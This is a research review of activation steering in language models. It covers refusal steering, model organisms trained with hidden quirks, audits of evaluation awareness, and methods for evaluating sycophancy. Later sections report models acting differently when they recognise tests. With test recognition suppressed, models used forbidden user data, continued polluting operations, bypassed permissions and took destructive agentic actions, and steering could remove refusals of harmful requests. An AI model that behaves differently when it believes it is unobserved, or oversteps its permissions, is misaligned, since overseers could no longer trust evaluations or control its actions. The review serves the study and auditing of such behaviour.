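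g(Θ) = ‖h(s′) − h(s) − λv‖²

Everything on the right depends on the weights, including v, which is a difference between averages of the model's activations. The function g is real-analytic, so either it is zero for all weights or the weights that make it zero have probability 0. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which it isn't zero, so the probability of an exact match with s′ is 0. There are only countably many possible prompts, so the probability of an exact match with any of them is also 0. "Almost surely" here means with probability 1 over the random starting weights. Someone could design a vector to match another prompt at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

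One experiment tested whether steered activations could be traced back to a prompt. It used three models with 0.5 to about 1 billion parameters, subtracting a refusal vector on ten prompts and adding an "evil" persona vector on ten. The SipIt algorithm recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeping the one that matches, and moving on to the next position. It recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on all the steered activations. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt, which then produced the ordinary, unsteered answer.

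This check is less demanding than it sounds, because the activation at the first position depends only on the first token. The number of natural activations there is therefore limited to the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and adding almost any sizeable vector would produce an activation that matches none of them. Mishra and colleagues therefore also tried longer prompts containing up to 64 examples of the steered behaviour. With 32 or more examples, the model often behaved as if steered, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as the number of examples grew. They conclude that prompting and steering work differently. However, a long prefix changes activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, and the total distance includes all of these changes.

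The theorem is very general because it concerns exact equality, which is also why it reveals little about mechanisms. It would still hold for a vector a billion times shorter, which would leave the model's answers unchanged. It builds on an earlier proof that two different prompts almost surely never produce the same activation. A paraphrase therefore doesn't reproduce the original prompt's exact state either, even if the model processes both in the same way. Mishra and colleagues don't establish how close a prompt could come to a steered state. Their theorem doesn't cover rounding, though their experimental results held in a model with weights rounded to four bits.

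Steering and prompting need separate tests, because if steering makes a model comply with harmful requests, that doesn't show that any prompt would. Whether the steered result is informative about how the model normally works depends on how far steering moved the activation and whether later layers process it as they would a natural one.

### What an instruction does inside the model

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how close steering comes to the effect of a prompt. They had a model write a response under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, then ran the same response through the model with and without the instruction. The difference at token i is what the instruction adds there:

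Δᵢ = hᵢ(with instruction) − hᵢ(without instruction)

If an instruction worked like ordinary steering, Δᵢ would be the same vector λv at every token. In Llama-3.2-3B, Δᵢ was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, and other models and traits gave similar results. Steering with a constant vector therefore doesn't imitate what a prompt does.

To compare methods, Heyman and Vandeputte divided the length of the error by the length of the instruction's own effect:

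relative error = ‖Δ(instruction) − Δ(steering)‖ / ‖Δ(instruction)‖

The error is 0 if steering perfectly reproduces the prompted activations and 1 if there is no steering. Methods that steered at one layer had errors above 1 at that layer, so they moved the activations further from the prompted ones than no steering would have. In later layers the error fell below 1, which suggests that the model partly corrects the unnatural change.

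A-PSR, their method with a trained vector at every layer and a strength that varies by token, came much closer. From layer 10 onwards, its error was lower than the error between different instructions for the same trait. A steered state can therefore be closer to a prompted state than the state produced by another suitable prompt is, even though the theorem rules out an exact match. A-PSR was trained to copy prompted activations, so this result doesn't apply to an ordinary difference of means.

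Copying the activations more closely didn't always make the steering more successful. Heyman and Vandeputte trained the same kind of single-layer intervention in two ways on formatting instructions. In Phi-3-mini, training it to copy the activations gave 29.3% accuracy, while training it only to make the desired answers more probable gave 62.8%. For several kinds of instruction, training barely reduced the copying error, probably because one direction per layer can't represent what the instruction does. So an intervention can score better while being less like the model's own process.

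### An edit that the model goes on to use

Shih and colleagues provide a clear positive case. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. At the token where the model had written this bit, the researchers changed the activation to represent the opposite value but left the text unchanged.

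If the model computes from the stored value, its next state should be the result of applying the next move to the edited bit. This happened in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits confined to the same number of random directions. The test used only cases where the original and edited bits led to different next states.

An edit that just pushed the model towards a fixed answer might also have succeeded, so they ran two more checks. First, they kept the edit and changed the next move, and the predicted state changed to match. Second, they copied in an activation from another run, whose next state differed from the one the current move required. In the first version of the task, the model followed the current move in 80% of these cases and the other run's continuation in 20%. The edit had therefore given the model a value to compute with.

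Shih and colleagues then tried a function vector, the kind of task vector that Nadaf also used, in the first version of this task. It produced the target next state in 64.3% of new cases, compared with 80% for the earlier edit. These similar success rates don't show that the two interventions made the same change. The cosine similarity between the changes was only 0.254, and between 5.7% and 13.4% of the function vector's squared length lay within the 16 directions that the earlier edit used. A random vector would be expected to have only 0.4% there (16 directions out of 3,584), so the changes partly overlapped. Later layers might also have turned the rest of the function vector into the stored value.

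### Comparing a steering vector with the natural change

Most concepts have no known rule like the one for moves and states. For ordinary tasks, Shih and colleagues tested whether a steering vector recreates the activation a model has when it does the task without steering. They did this in the past-tense and translation experiments, whose main scores appeared earlier.

Each prompt gave ten worked examples followed by a new word. In the correct version, every example had the right answer. In the shuffled version, the same answers were assigned to the wrong words, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. All the interventions started from the shuffled version and changed only the activation at the last token. The score is the gain in the log-probability of the target answer relative to an alternative, divided by the gain from copying in the correct version's activations at the chosen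 layer and every later one:

| Change to the shuffled run | Qwen2.5-7B, past tense | Llama-3.1-8B, translation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct activations, chosen layer and all later ones | 1 | 1 |
| Correct activation, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, full length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Steering vector, natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Four other directions, full length | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

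Copying at all the later layers selected the target answer on all 64 prompts in both models. This shows that a change at the last token can restore the task. If no such change could, the other failures would have been uninformative.

Copying the correct activation into one layer had almost no effect, so that activation alone is not enough to make the model do the task. Steering at that layer therefore can't have worked by restoring it.

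The steering vectors were many times longer than the change in activations that a correct prompt causes at the same layer. They failed when scaled down to that length, so a change of that size in the same direction cannot explain why the longer vectors worked.

The other directions test whether any large change to the activations would work. In Llama, none of them worked, so length alone doesn't explain the result. One was the natural difference between the correct and shuffled activations, scaled to the length of the steering vector. Since it failed, the steering vector in Llama isn't just a larger version of the natural change. In Qwen, the scaled natural difference worked at least as well as the steering vector, and so did a vector for another task.

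These results are less general than the table might suggest. The natural-length test adds little to the single-layer copy, because a vector of natural length was unlikely to work where the complete natural change doesn't. The chosen layers were also about a quarter of the way through each model, so later layers can attend to the shuffled examples again and overwrite what the researchers copied in. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there. A layer where a single copy does restore the task would be a better place to test whether steering imitates it.

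They also tested whether the vector starts a process that continues without it, by adding the vector at the usual layer and subtracting it at a later layer. Subtracting it soon afterward removed the task-specific effect, so the model hadn't quickly converted the vector into a lasting state. When they changed which labels stood for the answers, part of the effect stayed with the old labels, as in the tests with reassigned letters.

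### What a random vector can rule out

Random vectors of equal length are the most common control, but steering vectors can easily outperform them. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. A random vector of length 20 therefore extends only about 0.3 along whichever direction affects the behaviour. Outperforming this control is evidence that the steering vector's direction matters, but it doesn't establish that the direction represents the intended concept.

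The number of random vectors also matters, because a single one may have an unusually large or small effect. If a steering vector were no different from 99 random ones, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of having the largest effect. Random directions can also alter a model's safety behaviour, so an evaluator has to measure their effect rather than assume it is zero.

Vectors built the same way for other concepts are a harder test than random vectors, because they tend to lie in directions the model uses. With only the random control, the steering vector in Qwen would have looked specific to the past tense.

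### How refusal steering works

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traces what happens to a refusal vector after researchers add it to a model's activations. The vector could affect two parts of attention. The attention pattern determines how much information each token takes from each earlier token, and the attention values determine what that information is.

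To separate them, Cheng and colleagues ran each step of the answer twice. They recorded the attention patterns from an unsteered run, then forced the steered run to use those patterns at every layer. They did the same for the values. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B on 100 harmful requests, where steering should prevent refusal, and 100 harmless ones, where it should cause refusal. These are the average losses in steering success:

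| What they blocked | Loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All changes to attention patterns | 8.8 |
| All changes to attention values | 64.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on attention values | 47.0 |
| The vector's direct effect on the MLPs | 45.2 |

Steering worked mainly by changing what information attention carries, though the MLPs also contributed substantially. With its attention values frozen, the steered Llama model answered 99% of harmless requests, compared with 3% under normal steering.

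The vector's direct contribution to an attention head's values is the same for every prompt, apart from a scaling factor, which helps explain how one vector can cause refusal on unrelated requests. This doesn't show that attention patterns are unimportant for ordinary refusal, because the frozen patterns came from an unsteered run on the same text. The model was still attending to whatever it normally would, including any harmful words.

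Cheng and colleagues also looked for the connections between components that carry the steering effect. About 10% of the connections after the steering layer were enough to recover 85% of the effect, measured in logits. They compared a difference-of-means vector with two trained vectors in Gemma and Llama. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and a set found for one vector also worked for the others. A random set twice as large recovered less than 10% of the effect.

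This kind of result is useful when many vectors have the same effect. It remains uncertain which direction, if any, represents refusal, but refusal steering passes through these connections for all three vectors. This finding is only about steering, since the researchers didn't test whether the same connections produce refusals in the unsteered model. They kept only prompts on which steering had changed the answer, so their results don't explain why it fails on others. They also studied only refusal, with one steering layer per model.

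### Predicting steerability with the logit lens

If a steering vector has to pass through later layers to have an effect, knowing how directly its concept connects to the output should help predict whether steering will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested whether the logit lens can make this prediction. It used the share of prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token first, at the layer where that share is highest.

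Billa built 25 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers and about 22 prompts per answer. For each set, Billa computed a vector by taking the mean activation on prompts with the target answer and subtracting the mean on prompts with the other answer. Billa then added the vector to the activations on the prompts with the other answer and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. Across 24 of the sets, the rank correlation between the lens measure and the largest rise was between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models.

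Part of this comes from sets where both numbers were close to zero. Among sets with a lens score above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, though it stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. In an earlier comparison of five more varied sets, on subjects such as arithmetic and geography, the correlation was 0.18 and not statistically significant. Billa attributes this to differences in format and in the number of possible answers. A test over varied prompts would include the same differences.

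The explanation Billa offers is that the last steps of the model are roughly linear, so

logits(h + v) ≈ logits(h) + logits(v)

A steering vector can work because the output matrix turns it into a high score for the target token. A trained probe doesn't measure this. In Gemma-2-2B, probes identified the concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect.

A set on gender is an exception that is harder to explain. It had a lens score of 0.50, but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.012. The vector must have had little effect on the logits, because the starting probability was about 0.4, close to the behavioural boundary, where a given change in logits changes the probability most. This counts against Billa's suggestion that the starting probability left little room for improvement.

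Nadaf's steering sometimes succeeded where the lens showed no answer. This looks like the opposite of Billa's result, but the two studies steered towards different things. Billa's vectors promote one fixed answer, such as "Paris" on prompts about London, and can do so by acting directly on the output, which is what the lens measures. Nadaf's vectors have to produce a different answer for each word, so they must act on earlier steps, where the lens is unreliable. He also scored steering more leniently than the lens.

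The refusal study shows how a vector could work even when the logit lens can't decode it. The lens gave no meaningful words for Llama's difference-of-means vector. After the vector had passed through the value and output matrices of important attention heads, the lens gave words related to harm and refusal. Cheng and colleagues selected the words they display from the top 20 for each head, so this evidence is only suggestive, though it fits Nadaf's view that later layers translate a vector into an answer. A low lens score is therefore a reason to expect trouble when steering towards a fixed word, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the concept or that steering will fail.

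### The case for intervention as a test

Despite these problems, other kinds of evidence aren't necessarily better. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic descriptions of a feature can score well even on random structure. An intervention at least tests a prediction about behaviour, which is why Bhalla and colleagues treat a failed intervention as evidence against a feature's label.

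Joshi and colleagues discuss a related pragmatic view, which they attribute to Nanda and colleagues (2025). On this view, researchers should choose tasks where success would advance a larger goal, and judge interpretability methods by their results on those tasks. Measures such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations provide little information about what the model has learned. A defender of steering can add that requiring a steered state to match a natural one exactly is too strict, since even two paraphrases don't produce exactly the same state. If an intervention changes the intended behaviour without affecting others, and continues to do so on new prompts, the interpretation behind it has passed a serious test.

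Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task supports a broader claim only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on that task but fail elsewhere. They want researchers to state which explanations remain, so that others can predict when a method will stop working. They accept that a method without this guarantee may be good enough for exploration, but not for uses where safety depends on it.

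The two sides disagree less about experiments than about what to conclude from them. To support a steering vector, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence such as transfer to new kinds of prompt, specificity, and predictable results when researchers combine the vector with other interventions, all of which requires more interventions. Their objection is strongest against a single success on one set of prompts, because many vectors could achieve that.

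Editing the bit in Shih and colleagues' task gave much stronger evidence, because the interpretation predicted a different outcome for each next move, and few other explanations would predict the same pattern. No equally exact rule predicts what changing a refusal direction will do, but a similar test is possible. If the direction represents the model's judgement that a request is harmful, changing it should also change the reason the model gives for refusing and its answer when asked directly whether the request is harmful. A vector that only makes the opening words of a refusal more likely would probably fail that test.

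## Tests that use steering to discover facts about a model

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose a concept, built a vector for it and checked whether the expected behaviour appeared. A harder test is to show the results of an intervention to an investigator who doesn't know what to expect. The intervention succeeds if the investigator learns something true that they wouldn't have learned by questioning the unsteered model.

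Someone has to know the right answer to score these tests, so researchers train a model to have an unusual property, such as a false belief, and don't tell the investigator what it is. They call these models "model organisms."

### Naming a model's training topic

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, each given extra training on a narrow subject. Twenty learned a false fact from synthetic documents, six learned from bad advice (on investments, for example), and six learned to hide a secret word in a guessing game. One developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers.

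The researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions of each model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference in activations separately for each of the first five token positions j:

δⱼ = mean of [hⱼ(fine-tuned) − hⱼ(original)]

This text was unrelated to the training topic, so they could build the vector without guessing the topic. They then added a multiple of δⱼ at every token while the fine-tuned model answered 20 unrelated requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A grader model found the greatest strength at which the answers stayed coherent. For the joke, the cat-loving model's answer included "a cozy cat coffee", while a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

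The investigator was GPT-5. It received one steered and one unsteered answer to each request, along with lists of tokens that the logit lens and a related method had read from the vectors. It could also send a limited number of its own prompts to both versions of the model. A separate grader that knew the training objective scored its description from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a 2 required the general subject and higher scores required specific claims. Baseline investigators received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests:

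| Evidence given to the investigator | Extra prompts allowed | Score of 2 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered answers and token lists | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Steered answers and token lists | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

(One percent of 33 models is less than one model, so the last figure probably counts individual runs, of which there were five per model.)

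The evidence from the activations helped the investigator more than asking 50 extra questions did. It usually revealed the subject but much less often the details. The investigator also saw the token lists, so the benefit can't all be credited to steering. But the steered answers resembled the training data more closely than the unsteered ones did, which suggests that they were informative too.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models used these directions. They applied the general ablation formula from earlier, replacing each component along δⱼ with its value in the original model. This made all three models they tested worse at predicting their training documents, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. The models had apparently learned to represent the training topic whatever the text was about, which is a form of overfitting.

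Mixing ordinary text into the training data greatly weakened the traces, even with only one ordinary document for every ten on the topic. With equal amounts, no investigator averaged above 2. Broad training of the kind used to make a chat assistant left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic tests of interpretability methods.

### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

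Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much this kind of success depends on the training method. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven methods, including training on example conversations, synthetic documents, and pairs of better and worse answers. In the most realistic method, they mixed the quirk into the answer pairs that the model's developers had used, where it made up less than 2.5% of the data.

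A stronger quirk might be easier to find regardless of the training method, so they adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On prompts meant to elicit the quirks, the rates in the realistically trained versions of OLMo2-1B were 30.6% for the cake facts, 11.5% for Italian food and 80.5% for submarines. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in an average of 0.14% of answers across all the trained models.

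They built steering vectors from activation differences, much as Minder and colleagues had, and steered the models on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirks. An investigator language model that didn't know the quirk read the steered and unsteered answers and guessed what the quirk was. A separate judge that knew the quirk scored the guess from 1 to 5.

This separation matters because an investigator looking for submarines could easily find a hint of them in any story about the sea. The study's logit-lens scores lack this protection because the judge was given the quirk before marking tokens as relevant. To estimate how often the judge would mark tokens as relevant by chance, the researchers had it score models with a different quirk.

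The researchers also gave the investigator only the unsteered answers. It usually couldn't identify the quirk from them, but it often could for OLMo models that had learned about submarines from synthetic documents. The researchers excluded those models from the main results because a correct guess after steering would have shown little about the vector.

For each vector, the researchers ran the steering 16 times and gave each set of answers to five investigators. Three judges then scored each investigator's proposal. The resulting 240 scores per vector all come from the same 20 prompts.

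The training method made a large difference even when the quirks were equally common. The most realistic method almost always gave the lowest or second-lowest steering score for a given quirk. The other methods ranked differently across quirks and across the two base models. Changing the source of the training data also mattered, but shuffling the data made little difference.

Models trained on the answers of another model with the quirk were even harder to interpret. The clearest figures come from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The oracles led the investigator to the quirk in 41.1% of cases for models trained directly, but in 16.3% for models trained on another model's answers. Steering showed a similar drop in the smaller set of models the researchers tried it on.

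Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect, although it had greatly weakened the traces in the earlier study. The results may differ because the earlier study didn't keep the strength of the learned behaviour constant. In its Llama model, the traces almost disappeared when the training included a little ordinary text, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The two other models lost less of what they had learned, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

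Szablewski and colleagues report the highest score from three layers, but an auditor who doesn't know the quirk couldn't tell which layer produced it. The method also requires a version of the model without the quirk, which an auditor may not have.

### People who use steering to check an explanation

In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) studied eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they examined errors by CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Only one participant had used steering before. In one task, words written on an image misled the model. In the other, changing a man to a woman made the model choose a lower-status job. Each task had two example images, and participants could see the correct labels.

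At first, participants could only inspect a ranked list of the components that had contributed to the prediction, with descriptions and example images. They then received a slider m that changed a component's activation a:

a′ = a(1 + m)

Setting m to −1 removes the component, and setting it to 1 doubles it.

When participants had only the list, they looked for plausible connections, and two said they strongly trusted the explanations because the connections made sense. Once they could steer, all eight ran at least one causal test, and six based their trust on how the model responded. Five also pointed out limits to their conclusions without being asked, and three wanted wider validation, such as results on a full test set.

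All eight participants corrected the predictions in both tasks, averaging 2.1 attempts on the first and 1.5 on the second. But one participant fixed the error caused by written words just by moving sliders until the prediction changed, without noticing the words or finding the component responsible. Only one participant correctly understood what the slider did.

The study measured what people based their trust on, but not whether steering made their judgements more accurate. Testing accuracy would require including some plausible but wrong explanations, to see whether steering leads people to reject them. Labarta and colleagues also note that steering always came second, so practice could explain some of the change, and that both errors were easy to spot in the images. Seven of the eight participants tested a component by suppressing it, perhaps because the list ranked components by their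 contribution to the wrong answer.

### Developers' audits of frontier models

A developer auditing a new model has no known answers to check its findings against. In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers investigated whether the model behaved well in safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, some of the steering vectors they used were sparse-autoencoder features, and others came from contrasting statements, such as that a scenario is fictional or that it is real.

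Suppressing these representations made the model mention less often that it might be in a test. The settings that reduced such remarks most generally had higher rates of concerning behaviour. The card illustrates this with two scenarios and a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content". In one, the model had to train a content filter under competitive pressure and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data out. With the feature suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules. In the other, the model ran a mine that was polluting villages' water. It normally recognised a test and refused to continue, but with the feature suppressed, it kept maximising production.

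A pair of transcripts can't show how often either behaviour occurs. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs whether or not it is steered. In 20 pairs of runs, there is about an 85% chance (1 − 0.91²⁰) that only the steered model misbehaves in at least one pair. Anthropic also warns that individual transcripts vary by chance and bases its conclusion on the combined results.

The card acknowledges that those results have at least two explanations. One internal representation might both cause the remarks about testing and restrain bad behaviour, or making the remarks might itself restrain the model. Suppressing a feature for suspicious content could also make a model less cautious in general. If recognising tests instead restrains the model, suppressing the feature should have little effect in scenarios the model already treats as real.

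The researchers also examined whether the features explained behaviour without steering. They sampled ten answers to each of 100 artificial prompts designed to tempt the model to misbehave. They used an earlier version of the model because the final one too rarely answered without mentioning a test. Among answers that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. This suggests the features play some part in ordinary behaviour, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

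Anthropic adds that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, so the results don't imply strategic deception. Suppression never made Sonnet 4.5 behave worse than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. In the card, Anthropic also calls for more realistic tests, because even understanding perfectly how the model behaves in contrived scenarios would not establish how it behaves in real use.

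Later audits suggest that such results may not extend to every kind of misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppressing representations related to testing and monitoring made the model cooperate more with misuse, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. It also reports that misbehaviour tended to be higher in steering conditions with more awareness of testing. With only six conditions, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant.

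Another summary from the same site, *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, reports that vectors for calm, positive emotions increased destructive actions, while those for frustration and paranoia reduced them. The proposed reason is that positive emotions made the model deliberate less. Few people would have predicted this result from the vectors' names, so if it holds in the original data and across many tasks, it is a good example of learning something new from steering.

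### Testing explanations by editing the prompt

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, test explanations without changing any activations. Their automated method, CHIVE, has four steps:

1. Sample 30 answers to each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. Have a language model pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an investigating agent try 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, sampling new answers after each one to see how the rate of the behaviour changes.
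4. Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in 1 of 30. This is good evidence that the original names misled the model.

The researchers count an edit as having an effect if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it changes the rate by at most 15. With 30 answers in each group, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 points, so chance rarely produces a 50-point change. But the test is unsuitable for behaviour that stays rare after every edit, such as misconduct that occurs in 2% of answers, because its rate can never change by 50 points.

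Karvonen and colleagues used the results to test three tools that read activations: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether an edit would change the behaviour. Access to the tools didn't improve its predictions for either of two target models, and the overall result was the same with two other predictor models.

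The tools often described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated a cause in only 0.6% of cases. This may explain why activation tools do better on narrowly trained models, where the training topic stands out because it appears when nothing in the prompt suggests it. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually visible in the prompt, but the investigator has to work out that it is the cause.

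Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering from the tools because intervening on activations can be nearly the same as running the experiment whose result the investigator has to predict. Their negative result is therefore evidence about reading activations, and doesn't show that steering would fail.

System cards often describe what a model knew or believed. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, for example, reports that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. In a post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues argue that such statements often imply a causal claim. Saying that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them otherwise. The researchers recommend testing this by changing the prompt or the activations where possible, and treating causal claims as suggestive when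 they rest only on tools that read activations. They also point out that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

An edited prompt is still ordinary text, so the model's activations are ones that a real prompt can produce. But an edit can change several things at once. For example, removing every sign of a test may also simplify the task or make the stakes seem different. Steering can target the model's recognition of the test without changing the text, although the vector may alter other things too. The two methods have different weaknesses, so a result found with both is stronger evidence than a result found with only one.

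CHIVE also studies one conversation at a time. Renaming two parameters explains an error in one script but doesn't show whether parameter names mislead the model in other programs. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) applies the method to 4,000 more prompts with another model, Qwen3.6-27B. In that version, a language model describes each edit without being given its effect, so the outcome can't influence the description.

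## How to design a fair evaluation over varied prompts

Each experiment described so far guards against some sources of error, but none guards against all of them. Testing a claimed "sycophancy direction" is a good example of how to combine the safeguards. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, and published tests of directions for it disagree. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B away from agreeing with users and cut agreement on sycophantic topics by 89%, but the same method lowered it only from 96% to 85% in Mistral-7B. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, found no direction for giving in to user objections that was strong enough to use. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in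 LLMs*, reported that the sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues had almost no effect in Llama 2 7B.

Pres and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies to the lack of a standard procedure. They call for tests on prompts like those in the intended use, a measure that accounts for the model's probabilities, comparable results across behaviours, and a comparison with the unsteered model. The protocol described here meets these criteria and adds controls for wording, starting point and chance. In the worked examples, any number without a named source is illustrative.

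### State the claim and the prompts it covers

"Sycophancy" is too broad to test. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which the model repeats a user's false claim against its own usual answer, from genuine agreement with a true claim and from praise of the user. According to *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), a survey found that experts consistently called unwarranted praise sycophantic but disagreed about many other behaviours.

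A testable version of the claim might be that when a user states a factual belief in an English message, adding v makes this model more likely to endorse false beliefs, ablating v makes it less likely to, and neither changes how often it endorses true ones.

Writing out the claim makes it easier to see whether a measurement fits it. For example, Pres and colleagues scored the sycophancy vector by how much it changed the likelihood of truthful and hallucinated sentences. Their result suggests the vector had little effect on truthfulness, but it doesn't show whether the vector made the model give in to users.

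The researcher also has to specify the distribution of prompts that the claim covers. If the claim is about a deployed assistant, they can use a random sample of real conversations, which will contain each kind of prompt roughly as often as it occurs in use. If the claim is about mechanism, they can choose the mix of prompts themselves, such as equal numbers of single questions and objections to an earlier answer, but they have to state the proportions.

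Finally, the researcher should decide in advance how large an effect would support the claim. Aamir and Bin Adil required their direction to separate new cases of giving in from cases of holding firm with an AUROC of at least 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. In Qwen2.5-1.5B the best value was 0.582, slightly above 0.574, the limit they had set for what meaningless labels would produce. Without the 0.70 requirement, they might have reported a weak signal as a discovery.

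### Sample scenarios, then write several wordings of each

A scenario is one situation, such as a user who believes that people use only 10% of their brains. Topic, format and length should vary independently across scenarios. If all the medical scenarios are long and all the history ones are short, nobody can tell whether topic or length changed the effect of steering or ablation. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for multi-document tasks, avoids this problem by drawing each feature of a prompt at random, including the paraphrase of the instructions.

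Each scenario also needs a matching version in which the user states the truth. Buchan similarly tested both sides of every topic. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films, but it usually rejected the opposite opinion, so this agreement was not sycophancy. It was sycophantic about cats and dogs, agreeing with whichever the user preferred.

The next step is to write several wordings of each scenario, say five. A wording should change neither the facts nor the social pressure on the model. Buchan's model agreed with sycophantic items 93% of the time when the prompt asked it to reply as a friend in casual conversation, but 5% of the time under a neutral instruction. Aamir and Bin Adil found that even the ranking of different kinds of pressure depends on the model:

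| Objection to a correct answer | Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong answer | Llama-3.2-1B switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| The user is upset by the answer | 37.7% | 52.4% |

These are different kinds of prompt, not paraphrases, so the design should treat framing and pressure as separate features with their own shares.

Language models can write the paraphrases, but people need to check them. In *State of What Art?* (2024), human annotators accepted 90% of the automatic paraphrases for one benchmark and 84% for another. At these rates, if errors are independent, 41% to 57% of scenarios with five wordings would contain at least one faulty wording (1 − 0.90⁵ and 1 − 0.845⁵). *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) kept the answer options in their original order, so that only the wording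 of the question changed. If the answers are lettered, a separate test should reassign the letters, for the reasons given earlier.

Testing more wordings can make a model appear more sensitive to wording. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), the average gap between Llama-2-70B-chat's best and worst scores on a question was 16 points with two paraphrases, 34 with five and 44 with ten. A researcher should therefore report the standard deviation between wordings, which doesn't grow just because more wordings are tested.

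### Measure the unsteered model and group prompts by margin

Logits give the exact propensity for one-word answers, while free text requires repeated sampling. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an average score over n prompts into two parts:

variance of the average = (variance between prompts + variance within a prompt / samples per prompt) / n

More samples reduce only the second part, so they stop helping once that part is much smaller than the first. Miller advises against removing this noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. At temperature zero, a model that normally gives in to a prompt 51% of the time would always give in to it, so the test would no longer measure the behaviour users would see.

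The researcher can then group the prompts into bands by margin, for example:

- near the boundary: a propensity between −1 and 1 logits, or a probability between 27% and 73%
- moderately far: between 1 and 4 logits from the boundary
- far: more than 4 logits away, or a probability below 1.8% or above 98.2%

Prompts where the model already shows the behaviour and prompts where it doesn't belong in separate groups, because steering towards the behaviour can do little to increase it when it is already present.

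Sampling gives a poor estimate of how far a prompt is from the decision boundary when that distance is large. If a model agrees in all 20 samples, its true rate of agreement could be 86% (since 0.86²⁰ is about 5%) or 99.9999%, a difference of about 12 logits. This affects Buchan's main comparison. Unsteered agreement was similar for sycophantic items (93.2%) and correct statements of fact (95.7%), but steering reduced it by 88.9% and 14.3%, respectively. Buchan reasonably concludes that this gap can't be explained by how much room each rate had to fall. But the model could have been much further from the boundary on the facts, where the same change in logits flips fewer answers. Buchan acknowledges that the measure used to predict these effects may reflect how shallow the model's agreement is. Comparing the logits of "YES" and "NO" before steering would show how much of the gap comes from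 differences in the starting distance.

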